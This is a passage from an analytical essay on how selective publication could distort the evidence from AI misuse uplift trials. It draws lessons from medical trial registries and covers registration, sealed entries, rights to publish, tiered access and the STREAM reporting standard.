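| Preference for striking results | 90% | 40% | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Both, acting independently | 36% | 36% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% |

With both filters, a trial has to pass the security review and then attract a journal's interest, so its chance of publication is 0.4 × 0.9 whether or not it finds uplift. The share of published trials that find uplift is therefore right on average, but only about seven trials appear. Even if half of all trials find uplift, chance alone will split seven of them six to one or more unevenly about one time in eight.

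The filters cancel here only because the invented percentages mirror each other. The filters might also not be independent, since reviewers may clear mainly the mildest findings of uplift, which journal editors also find least striking. If a cleared uplift trial had a 60 percent chance of publication instead of 90 percent, the published share would fall to 40 percent.

Companies and universities can also withhold different kinds of results. Suppose companies ran ten of the 20 trials under the security review, universities ran the other ten under the preference for striking results, and half of each group's trials found uplift. The combined published record would show the correct 50 percent, but only 31 percent of the published company trials would show uplift, compared with 69 percent of the published university trials. A reader might conclude that companies' models are safer or that academics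 exaggerate, even though both groups found uplift at the same rate.

Real filters can be much stronger than these. Andrews and Kasy estimate from replications in experimental economics and psychology that statistically significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. At a ratio of 30, if half of all studies found an effect, 97 percent of the published ones would show it. In research on minimum wages, significant findings of job losses were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant findings. In research on treating children for parasitic worms, the estimate was that studies finding no significant effect on body weight were more likely to be published. That estimate was too uncertain to rule out an absence of selection, but it illustrates how a/b could be below 1.

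### Effect sizes shift too

Selective publication also changes how large the average effect looks. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, and many teams measure this in trials with 50 people per group. By the usual normal approximation, about 29 percent of the trials will show a statistically significant difference. The average gain in those trials will be about 18 percentage points, because only an unusually large gap is significant in a trial that small. The average gain in the other 71 percent will be about 7 points.

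The true gain is 10 points. Even if every study were reported accurately, publishing only the significant results would make the gain look nearly twice as large, and publishing only the null results would make it look about a third smaller.

### How far off could the record be?

Dividing the published odds by a/b would correct them, but nobody has measured that ratio for uplift trials. A cruder method gives a range and requires only the number of hidden trials. Suppose one of four visible trials finds uplift and three more are hidden. The share of all seven that found uplift is then between 1/7, or 14 percent, if none of the hidden trials found it, and 4/7, or 57 percent, if all three did.

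If k of n visible trials find uplift and m trials are hidden, the share of all trials that find uplift lies between k/(n + m) and (k + m)/(n + m). The width of that range is m/(n + m), the hidden share of all trials, whatever the visible ones found. If the three unpublished studies among the 16 in the interviews were the only ones missing, the range would be 19 percentage points wide. If as many misuse trials were hidden as visible, it would be 50 points wide.

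These limits hold for any filter, but they are pessimistic, since hidden trials would rarely all have the same result. A less extreme approach is to calculate how strong a filter would have to be to overturn the impression the published trials give. Suppose one in four published trials found uplift, which is odds of 1 to 3. For half of all completed trials to have found uplift, those that did would have to be a third as likely to be published as the rest. A filter that strong seems possible for a classified programme but surprising for university research.

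A similar worst case exists for average effects. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, describe a limit that Copas and Jackson derived in 2004. If all trials are equally precise, it reduces to:

largest possible bias = σ × φ(z) / q

Here q is the published share of all trials, z is the value below which a share q of a standard normal distribution falls, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. σ is the spread of the trials' results, including both chance variation and any real differences between trials. The bias reaches this limit when the hidden trials are exactly those with the lowest results or exactly those with the highest.

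With four of seven trials published, q is 0.57 and the largest bias is 0.69σ. Suppose the true effect is the same in every trial, and each trial has a standard error of 0.51 on the log risk ratio, as in the invented 100-person trial. The bias is then at most 0.35, which multiplies or divides the risk ratio by up to 1.42. If the four published trials average a risk ratio of 1.5, the corrected ratio could be anywhere from 1.06 to 2.1. That range doesn't include the uncertainty from having only four small trials.

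When trials differ in precision, the limit also depends on the assumption that less precise trials are no more likely to be published than more precise ones. Hu and colleagues show that this assumption can fail when publication depends on how large an effect is relative to its standard error, and propose a way to compute limits under a weaker assumption. It could also fail for uplift trials because a government's large, realistic trial may be much more likely to stay secret than a student's small pilot.

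### Antidepressants, where someone could count

Calculating a and b requires a list of every trial, including the hidden ones. The FDA has such a list for new drugs, because companies must register with it every trial they intend to use to support an application for approval, and then submit the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) is the source of the antidepressant case that McGauran and colleagues recount. Turner's team obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, and searched for a published article on each trial.

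Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive, so a is 0.97, and 14 of the other 36, so b is 0.39 and a/b is 2.5. Multiplying the true odds of 38 to 36 by 2.5 gives published odds of about 2.6, or 73 percent positive. This matches the published record, in which 37 of 51 trials were ones the FDA had judged positive.

The results in the journals looked even better, at 94 percent positive, because 11 articles presented a disappointing trial as a success. Nine of them left out the result on the main measure the researchers had originally chosen, and the other two gave it less prominence than a better result. Missing trials and favourable write-ups therefore contributed about equally to the rise from 51 to 94 percent.

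The journal articles also reported a larger average effect than the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues measured the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations so they could compare trials that used different depression scales. The average difference was 0.31 in the FDA's data on all 74 trials and 0.41 in the articles, an increase of 32 percent. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11 to 69 percent. In the FDA's data, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Missing trials therefore explain roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 increase, and differences between the articles and the FDA's figures explain the remaining 0.04.

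The published and unpublished trials were about the same size, with medians of 153 and 146 patients, so size does not explain why some went unpublished. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit papers or journals had rejected them.

*Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, counts 32 that never had an article of their own but finds 23 of them in papers that combined several trials. The papers gave individual results on the original question, whether the drug worked better than placebo, for just 22 percent of the trials published only this way. These trials closely resemble the summary-only trials in system cards, in that a search would find them but a reader would not learn what each one had shown.

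The problem has since become smaller. In a 2022 follow-up with the same title as the earlier study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones. The average effect was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. That inflation is half of what the earlier study found.

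Publication bias in the antidepressant trials favoured positive results, which suited the companies selling the drugs, whereas AI developers usually hope for null results from misuse trials. If an equally strong bias worked in the opposite direction and half of all trials found uplift, only 29 percent of the published trials would report it. The medical case shows that a distortion this large can persist for years in a well-studied field, but it gives no reason to assume that the bias in uplift trials has the same strength or direction.

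### Why the usual tests don't help

Turner and colleagues had the FDA's archive. Reviewers without such an archive often use a funnel plot, a graph of each study's estimated effect against its precision. Large studies cluster near the average at the top, while small ones scatter more widely below, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with null results are missing, one lower corner of the funnel looks empty. Statistical tests check whether the plot is more lopsided than chance would produce.

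Funnel plots are a poor fit for uplift trials. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, advise against testing for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, and say that many more may be necessary when the underlying effects differ. The two inventories of trials compiled in 2026 name at least 12 controlled studies between them, but some of these measured the quality of written plans and others counted people who finished laboratory work, so their results are not comparable on one graph. Some also lack the sample size or interval needed to plot them.

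An even bigger problem is that the usual interpretation assumes significant, desirable results are more likely to be published. Sterne and colleagues write that publication bias can probably be excluded if small studies show less benefit than large ones. That is reasonable for a medical treatment. But small trials produce the most extreme estimates, so a security review that blocked findings of very large uplift would remove many small trials with high results. The remaining small trials would then show less uplift than the large ones, and a reader applying the rule would conclude that there was probably no publication bias, even though the review had caused it.

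Security review also doesn't necessarily select studies by statistical significance. A reviewer might block a null result because it shows where people failed, or approve a study that found a large effect because the task was harmless. If withheld trials differ from published ones mainly in their subject, their absence may leave no visible gap in the graph.

Funnel plots missed the publication bias in the antidepressant trials, even though those trials had far more data than the uplift studies and a simpler filter on what was published. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* (Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud, 2012) plotted the published results for each of the 12 drugs and found no sign that small trials showed greater benefit, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing.

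They also tried two statistical corrections and compared the results with the FDA's data. One correction, which estimated what an infinitely precise trial would have found, reduced the apparent effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) by 99 percent, even though every fluoxetine trial had been published and the FDA's data showed a clear benefit. The other gave extra weight to the kinds of trial least likely to be published, and came close to the FDA's figure for some drugs but not for others. For sertraline, it estimated an effect of 0.36, compared with 0.25 in the FDA's data and 0.42 in the published articles. Both methods assumed that any bias favoured the drug, whereas a correction for uplift trials would have to establish the direction of the bias.

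Replication offers another way to measure a publication filter. Andrews and Kasy point out that, without selection, a large original effect followed by a small one in the replication should be as common as the reverse. If one order is more common, researchers can use the imbalance to estimate how likely some results are to be published relative to others. The method requires a set of published trials that other teams have repeated with the same protocol. Uplift trials would also have to be repeated with the same models, which developers may have changed or retired by then.

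### Which direction is more likely

No test can currently settle whether the missing studies make the risk look smaller or larger than it is, so the remaining evidence is about incentives and known decisions on what to publish. Several alarming findings did reach the public: SecureBio and Scale AI's large effect on biology questions, Amazon's radiological result and Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. So for at least some kinds of team, the chance of publishing an alarming finding is not close to zero. But we cannot tell from these cases how many similar findings stayed private.

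For trials by companies and governments, a/b is probably below 1, because their security, legal and commercial concerns weigh mostly against publishing a large effect. For small university studies, the ratio is more likely to be above 1, because researchers tend to abandon null results.

Companies and governments have run or paid for many of the realistic misuse trials. The missing trials therefore seem somewhat more likely to lead readers to underestimate uplift than to overestimate it, at least for the most dangerous tasks. This conclusion is based on incentives, and a few well-documented hidden null results could reverse it.

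### The dispute over biological risk

A disagreement in 2024 and 2025 shows how hard it is to tell what effect hidden evidence has. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public research and concluded that current language models and specialised biological AI tools "do not pose an immediate risk". The 13 researchers came from universities, a research institute and AI developers including Cohere and Mistral. They first circulated the paper in December 2024 and presented it at a conference in June 2025. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help people with basic training. OpenAI had also said its models were approaching its threshold for high biological risk.

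The paper's evidence on language models came mainly from four human studies. One, a classroom exercise, had no comparison group. The others were RAND's attack-planning exercise, OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 and Anthropic's trial of Claude 3. RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift", but Peppin and colleagues could not find the sample size or tell whether the difference was significant. Yet in the heading of their table, they describe the increase as non-significant in every study that made a comparison with the internet, which their entry for Claude 3 does not support.

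The public record consisted of three controlled trials, none of which found clear evidence of uplift. By the worst-case formula, the true share of trials with such evidence could be anywhere from 0 to 25 percent if one more trial were hidden, and as high as 50 percent if three were. The three public trials were also not very independent, because the consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in all of them.

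Such a record could also arise without hidden trials. If AI doubled the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, three trials with 50 people per group would all miss the effect about 35 percent of the time. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and warn against reading their paper as a dismissal of the danger. They also argue that planning is only an early part of an attack, since someone would still have to make and spread the agent, which the trials had not tested.

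Better models are the simplest explanation for the change in tone. None of the controlled trials in the review tested a model newer than Claude 3, released in March 2024. The conference version of the paper already cites OpenAI's assessment that its "deep research" system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed human performance on several biology benchmarks. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial then found more uplift from Opus 4 than from the less capable Sonnet 4. The review could therefore have read the evidence on 2023 and early 2024 models correctly and still have been out of date a year later. But the wet-lab trial in the summer of 2025 found no significant uplift even with newer models, so better planning scores did not prove that novices could do the physical work.

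The two sides were also answering different questions. Peppin and colleagues asked whether the evidence supported a claim of increased risk, and they introduce their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Anthropic asked whether it could rule the risk out. When a confidence interval is wide, the answer to both questions is no. The wet-lab trial, for example, neither demonstrated uplift nor ruled out a doubling. That result will reassure someone who wants proof of danger before acting, but not someone who wants proof of safety. Anthropic took the second view when it strengthened Opus 4's safeguards as a precaution.

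People who agree about uplift could still disagree about risk. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that biological attacks are extremely rare, although American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year. In the article, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University observes that people who have the skills don't necessarily want to use them. A reader persuaded by this could accept a large uplift figure and still expect few attacks. Another could reply that the few people who do want to attack are more dangerous once they no longer need a doctorate.

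The remaining possibility is private evidence, and developers certainly had more information than the public. But Anthropic decided to prepare the stronger safeguards before it had results for Opus 4, and a forecast of steady improvement would have been enough to justify that decision.

The explanation would be much stronger if a trial from before December 2024 had found large uplift and become public only later. One trial from that period, an eight-person laboratory pilot that Anthropic described in 2025, found no evidence of uplift. If Peppin and colleagues had known about it, they would have had one more null result to cite, though a very weak one. Better models and a stricter demand for proof of safety can account for most of the change between the review and the developers' warnings. Private trials may have contributed, but the public sequence of events can be explained without them.

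## Would registering trials and protecting the right to publish help?

Nobody can say whether an alarming uplift trial from before December 2024 stayed private, because nobody had to record that such a trial was under way. Medicine's main remedy is a registry, a public database where researchers enter a trial before anyone knows its result. If the result never appears, outsiders can still use the entry to count the trial as missing and ask its sponsor what happened.

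A registry gives readers the number of hidden trials, which the worst-case formula needs, but not their results. In the earlier security review example, four of the 13 published trials (31 percent) found uplift. A reader who knows that seven more trials exist can work out that the share among all 20 is between 20 and 55 percent, a wide range that contains the true figure of 50 percent. Turner's team could go further with the antidepressant trials because the FDA had their results as well as a list of them.

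### Four kinds of commitment

People use "registration" loosely for several commitments, and researchers can make one without the others.

| Practice | What researchers commit to | Problem it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A public record that the trial exists | Trials that vanish | Researchers can still pick the most convenient outcome |
| Preregistration | Questions, outcomes and analysis plan, fixed before they see the data | Switching outcomes after seeing the results | The results may never appear |
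| Registered report | A plan that a journal reviews, and agrees to publish, before results exist | Journals rejecting null results | Review delays the start, and a security reviewer can still block the paper |
| Results deadline | Results by a fixed date | Neglect and long delays | Sponsors may ignore the deadline |

Some preregistration services let researchers keep a plan private until they choose to release it. The date stamp then proves that the plan came before the trial, but a private plan doesn't reveal a trial that the researchers decide not to publish.

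Registered reports would help most with the null results of small university trials, which researchers often abandon. But the delay is a serious drawback, because reviewers have to approve the plan before participants start, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one in the plan.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8 percent) did. All of the later trials but none of the earlier ones were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

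If registration had this effect, it most likely did so by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related measure showed a significant benefit. If researchers had been free to make one of those measures the main outcome, they could have claimed success in up to 14 of the 25 trials (56 percent), almost exactly the earlier rate. Chance alone produces many such findings. A useless drug tested on 20 independent measures has about a 40 percent chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one.

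But the study can't establish that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. The registered trials were all recent and the unregistered ones all old, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin checked some of the alternatives. Researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods, so tougher comparisons don't explain the change. Drug companies had supplied money or medicines for 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results if it had any effect. Better routine care could still explain the drop, because it leaves a new treatment less to improve, and so could the institute's closer involvement in running its later trials.

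Another reason for doubt is that the study counts a trial as registered if it was entered in the registry before publication, a much weaker standard than registration before the trial starts. Twelve of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before Congress passed the 1997 law that created the registry. Many of those twelve must have been registered after they were under way, though perhaps before anyone had seen the results.

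The study also doesn't show that registration reveals unpublished trials. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because nearly all of them get published, so their evidence is about what published papers claim. Uplift researchers face the same temptation to choose a main outcome after seeing the results, since one team may want a striking effect and another a reassuring null result. Fixing the main outcome in advance makes this harder for both teams.

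### A legal deadline that many sponsors missed

A 2007 US law requires sponsors of certain trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A regulation that took effect in 2017 settled which trials the law covers and allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the whole registry in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (41 percent) and late for another 964, while the remaining 1,523 had no results in the registry.

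DeVito and colleagues found no record of any fines, although they estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion. The FDA told them it aimed for voluntary compliance. The share of trials reporting on time had not improved since July 2018.

After adjustment for other differences, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside government. Trials run by the US government had the worst record, with 31 percent reported on time. Sponsors with many registered trials also did far better than those with few, perhaps because they employ people to handle the paperwork. If uplift trials followed the same pattern, large developers would meet a deadline more often than small academic teams. However, a drug company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell anything, and an AI developer may not have to.

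The study could not measure how much reporting the law caused, because it had no comparable group of trials outside the law and no reliable count from before the regulation. Earlier researchers had found lower reporting rates, but they had included trials that the law turned out not to cover. The study does show that more than a third of due results went unposted under a legal duty with no visible enforcement. Nobody had tried fines, though it is reasonable to believe they would fix this.

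Some of the 1,523 trials may have appeared in journals, so they were not necessarily secret. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials linked to seven universities, though the law did not cover all of the trials. Only 46 percent had results in the registry, but 81 percent had reported results somewhere within five years. 64 percent had been registered before they began, and the rest were registered late or not at all.

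Outsiders could produce these counts only because the registry existed. When the World Health Organization declared that the methods and results of all trials should be available, Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, had called for routine audits. DeVito's team later built a public website that names each overdue trial and its sponsor. Registries also let readers compare a trial's registry entry with its journal article. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between the two in 74 percent of the late-stage trials they checked. Discrepancies may be trivial or accidental, but someone who had only the journal article would not know about them.

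None of these duties applies to uplift studies. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the US law applies to trials of regulated drugs, biological products and medical devices. The law does not cover studies of behavioural interventions, and a study of people using a chatbot to plan an experiment involves no regulated medical product.

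### Which uplift trials had a plan on record

The wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues is the clearest example of a preregistered misuse trial. They preregistered completion of the core sequence as the main outcome and success on individual tasks as secondary. They also preregistered an intermediate milestone for each task, and the AI group did better on every milestone except the one for producing a virus.

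Without that plan, a team looking for uplift could have chosen a different main result from the same data, such as the significant difference on the cell task among people who attended regularly, or the AI group's lead on 21 of 22 steps. Readers can check the plan and see that neither was the main test. But preregistration can't fix a main outcome that turns out to be too hard for almost everyone, as the core sequence did.

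If the Claude Opus 4.5 system card is the only public record of the two limits that Anthropic preregistered, readers have to trust that the company set them before seeing the scores. A dated entry in an outside registry would let readers check this.

The main account of methods in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* doesn't mention preregistration, so it's unclear whether the study was preregistered. The study does show why a dated plan is useful even when nobody has acted badly. Some participants found questions from one test posted online in full, so the researchers sensibly stopped collecting data on that test early and gathered more on others. The scores are unlikely to have influenced this decision, because the researchers who ran the data collection had no access to the results until collection ended. With a plan on record, they could have logged the change and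 the reason for it on the day they made it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would make such a log standard. Among its 33 guidelines, one asks researchers to do the following:

- register the trial before it starts and give the registry's address and the date
- publish the full protocol and analysis plan, including earlier versions
- report whether they followed the plan, and justify any departure as it happens
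- separate the analyses they planned from those they thought of later.

Other guidelines call for studies to fix a single main outcome in advance and to state who had authority over publication. The paper also warns that preregistration "without outcome disclosure provides weak protection against selective reporting".

The guidelines cover every kind of AI trial and make no exception for dangerous subjects. A full public protocol for a weapons-related task could include the task itself and its grading rubric. Evaluators of sensitive trials therefore need to separate the facts that prove a trial exists from its full protocol.

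### What a sensitive trial could safely register

A short public entry might need only seven fields. The example below is invented.

| Field | Example | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A named AI developer | Shows whom to ask about the result |
| Date of entry | 1 March 2027, before the first session | Shows that nobody yet knew the result |
| Broad domain | Biology | Allows counts by subject |
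| Planned sample size | 120 people in two equal groups | Shows what size of effect the trial could detect |
| Type of participant | Students with no laboratory training | Shows whom the result applies to |
| Model class | General-purpose language model | Separates chatbots from specialised tools |
| Status date | 1 March 2028 | Sets a day by which the sponsor must account for the trial |

On the status date, the sponsor would have to say whether the trial was published, summarised, withheld, abandoned or still running, but would not have to release the result. US medical law also allows legitimate delays. DeVito and colleagues found 666 trials that were past the ordinary deadline but had a time-limited certificate allowing later reporting. A sponsor that withholds an uplift trial could similarly be given a new date on which to report the trial's status again.

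Even without a result, a trial's registry entry would help readers judge a later claim of "no significant uplift", because it would show the planned sample size. A trial with 60 people per group has only about a 34 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10 to 20 percent.

An entry this short could still reveal too much. Competitors might infer from a new entry that a developer has a model nearly ready for release. For a government trial, even the broad domain could be classified. Several entries in quick succession might reveal that a sponsor had found something worth following up. Vaguer fields or a delay before publication would reduce these risks, but would also make it harder for outsiders to match entries with results.

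The word "withheld" is a harder problem, because it can give away the finding. With p, a and b as in the earlier formula for published odds:

odds that a withheld trial found uplift = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

In the security review example, half the trials found uplift (p), and the review published 40 percent of those (a) and 90 percent of the others (b). The odds that a withheld trial found uplift are therefore 0.6 / 0.1, or six to one, so anyone who saw "withheld" on an entry could infer with 86 percent confidence that the AI had helped. For most trials, that inference is no more dangerous than a headline effect size, and a health agency would learn as much from it as an attacker would. But a sponsor that wanted to hide the finding would not have managed to do so by withholding the results.

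If a equals b, both the leak and the publication bias disappear. Security reviewers could come close to that by deciding before the trial what they will release regardless of the result, such as the overall effect and its interval but no breakdown by stage. They would still need an emergency exception for a result that was itself hazardous, and each use of the exception would reveal something about the result.

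### Sealed entries

Alternatively, sponsors could give the full entry to a trusted body, which would publish only the fact that the entry exists. The body could release yearly totals, for instance that sponsors had registered 12 misuse trials and reported five. Readers could then calculate the worst-case range without learning which company had tested what. If a domain had only two or three sponsors, even the totals might identify them, so the body would have to combine domains.

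Cryptography could help seal a registration. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. A sponsor could publish the fingerprint on the day it registers and the document years later, and anyone could check that the two match. If the entry is short, the sponsor would need to add a long random number before hashing it, so that nobody could work out the contents by guessing. With 50 possible sponsors, ten domains, 500 sample sizes and 365 dates, there are only about 91 million combinations, which an ordinary computer could quickly test against the fingerprint.

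A cryptographic fingerprint alone would not stop a sponsor from sealing several contradictory plans and later opening the one that fitted the result. It also would not force anyone to open an embarrassing plan. Sealing therefore also requires an institution to hold the documents, match them with trials and chase the overdue ones.

Sealing also weakens outside audits, and ClinicalTrials.gov is a small-scale example. To protect commercial confidentiality, the registry doesn't disclose whether a trial belongs to certain applications to the FDA. DeVito's team had to leave a trial out of its count when that fact decided whether the law applied. If a registry were fully sealed, outsiders could not do the count and would have to trust the one done by the body that runs the registry.

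Public entries therefore seem the better default for universities, non-profits and trials of released models, with sealed entries for classified work and unreleased systems. Neither kind would reveal a study that its sponsor never registers. In medicine, leading journals gave researchers a strong reason to register by refusing to publish unregistered trials. That pressure would work on academics who run uplift studies, but it would have little effect on a developer that publishes results in its own system card. Funders, governments or the outside evaluators whom developers hire would have to require registration instead.

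### Who controls publication

A contract can secure an evaluator's right to publish, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, but the more an evaluator relies on the developer, the less it can demand. A university team that pays for a public model and recruits its own participants needs nobody's permission to publish. An evaluator that wants an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or a guarantee that the model won't change during the study needs the developer's cooperation, and may also need its money. Even an evaluator with the right to publish may hesitate to use it if the developer can refuse access next time.

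An evaluator can be completely free to reach its own conclusions but lack the right to publish them, so the wording of public funding statements matters. Hong and colleagues state that their funders had no authority over the trial's design. RAND, where several of Paskov's team work, says that clients and donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. Only DeVito and colleagues deal directly with publication, stating that their funder had no role in the decision to submit the paper.

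Approval before publication is the strongest power a contract can give a developer, because it lets the developer choose which results to publish after seeing them. A fixed review period is much less harmful, because the evaluator may publish when it ends even if the developer objects. The length still matters, because if a trial finishes a month before a model's release, a 60-day review delays publication until a month after the release.

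A developer with a right to redact has good reason to remove attack steps, ways around safeguards and details of unreleased products. But if the contract lets it remove anything "confidential", it could also remove the sample size or the main result. A narrower contract would list what the developer may remove and guarantee disclosure of at least the trial's existence, the number of participants, the main outcome, and the effect with its uncertainty interval. An independent expert could settle disputes about what is hazardous and, where necessary, attest to withheld details.

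 The parties should agree all this before the trial starts, when neither side knows which result it will want to protect.

A single evaluator that insists on such terms may lose the work to a less demanding competitor. If the main evaluators adopted the same clause, or funders refused to pay for trials without it, developers would have fewer ways to avoid it. Paskov and colleagues report that several of the remedies their interviewees proposed require organisations across the field to coordinate, and that private evaluations and poor incentives make this harder.

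A contract could require the evaluator to register the trial before the first session. If the developer later blocked the paper, anyone checking the registry could see that the trial had no published results. But when a developer runs a trial with its own staff, no outside evaluator is there to negotiate a right to publish. Developers ran five of the nine controlled studies in Amazon's list, and for trials like those, only a registry or a legal duty to disclose would reveal that a result was missing.

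## How can a sensitive result be reported safely?

A contract can guarantee that a result is released, but someone still has to decide what the report will contain. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed framed this decision as "a question of granularity and audience", meaning how much detail should go to whom, rather than a choice between openness and secrecy.

Some of the missing details would be safe to publish. One interviewee complained that model cards often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked through a planning exercise.

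### One study for three audiences

Suppose 120 students each write a plan for a sensitive biological project, half of them with AI. Specialists mark the plans out of 100, and 60 is a pass. Twelve of the 60 students without AI pass, and so do 21 of the 60 with it. The risk ratio is 1.75, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.95 to 3.2. The sponsor could divide the study like this:

| Audience | What they receive | What they can check |
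|---|---|---|
| The public | Design, type of participant, group sizes, safeguards in place, numbers who passed, and the ratio with its interval | Whether the trial was large enough to support the claim |
| Vetted researchers | The grading rubric and an anonymised record for each participant | Whether the result depends on the pass mark or on one lenient grader |
| Cleared officials | The tasks, plans and chat transcripts | Whether the task resembles a real threat, and what the AI contributed |

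A vetted researcher might find that with a pass mark of 70, ten students pass without AI and 13 with it, which lowers the ratio to 1.3. Nobody could discover that from the public figures. An official reading the transcripts might notice that the AI had mostly tidied up people's prose, in which case the higher marks would be weak evidence of danger.

This arrangement is called tiered access. The middle level can be useful, as when analysts re-examined the wet-lab trial's notebooks and changed the explanation for a null result. Those analysts already knew the original team, but a formal system would give qualified strangers the same chance if an institution agreed to vet them, store the records and log who read what.

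### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to settle what belongs at the public level. Its authors revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance (3 criteria):** the danger that the test bears on, the scores that would reassure or alarm, and a sample question.
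- **Test construction and grading (9):** the number of questions, who wrote the answers, and how graders worked.
- **Elicitation (3):** the model version, the safeguards in place, and how hard the testers tried to get the best performance.
- **Model performance (3):** the scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline performance (5):** how people did on the same test, or why the report makes no such comparison.
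- **Interpretation (5):** the conclusion, what would have changed it, the outlook for the next few months, the time allowed for considering the results before release, and any disagreements.

A report earns one point, half a point or no points on each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues consider it sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion that applies. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer can't rely on readers to look up the human scores in another paper.

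The standard allows developers to redact hazardous details. In one invented example, the developer blanks out the pathogen and the procedure but leaves the question's structure, its difficulty ranking and the rough length of the answer. A developer that has to leave out more loses no points if it gives the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement in the report.

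Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They count 23 criteria, presumably because some of the standard's 28 are alternatives, such as separate questions about human and automated graders. At least one report fully met eight of these, and at least one partly met another eight. None met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and describing what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Individual tests did much worse than the three reports combined. The best-described test in the Gemini report at least partly met only five of the 19 criteria that applied to it.

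Leaving out harmless detail can change how readers interpret a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used a version with one correct answer per question. When the test's designers ran a harder version, in which a model had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and the designers published their recommended version only later, but readers of its report had no warning that the easier version might hide a difference.

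All three people who wrote this assessment also helped write STREAM. They sent their findings to the companies for comment and acknowledge that others could reasonably score some items differently. No one appears to have published scores for the 2026 system cards.

The main limitation for uplift studies is that McCaslin and colleagues wrote this version of the standard for benchmarks. Reed and colleagues therefore did not score Anthropic's planning trial, the only human trial of a current model that any of the three companies reported. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations and 50 percent of OpenAI's, so at least half of these companies' evaluations fell outside the standard.

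An appendix to STREAM offers preliminary guidance on human trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that evaluators report:

- how they chose the task, and whether they consulted specialists
- how they recruited participants, and what "novice" meant in practice
- what the trial was and was not large enough to show
- what they did to stop the control group from using AI
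- what AI training participants received, and whether the models had safeguards.

Following these recommendations earns no points, and the 28 criteria do not measure whether a test is well designed. A developer could earn full marks by perfectly describing a badly designed test, though a reader would at least be able to see the flaws.

### A statement that a reader can check

In an attestation, an independent party states that it has seen the withheld details and whether they support the published claim. "Independent experts reviewed the study and found it sound" meets that definition but tells a reader almost nothing. An example passage in STREAM, written to illustrate a different criterion, is more informative. In it, six government biosecurity experts review a developer's methods in detail and confirm its risk category from the test results. But the passage doesn't name the experts or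 their agency, or show whether they rechecked any of the results.

For the trial of 120 students, a useful attestation might report that:

- a named public institute received the rubric, all 120 plans and the transcripts
- it picked 30 plans at random and regraded them without knowing who had used AI
- it disagreed with the original pass or fail decision on three of them
- it recalculated the risk ratio from the individual records and also got 1.75
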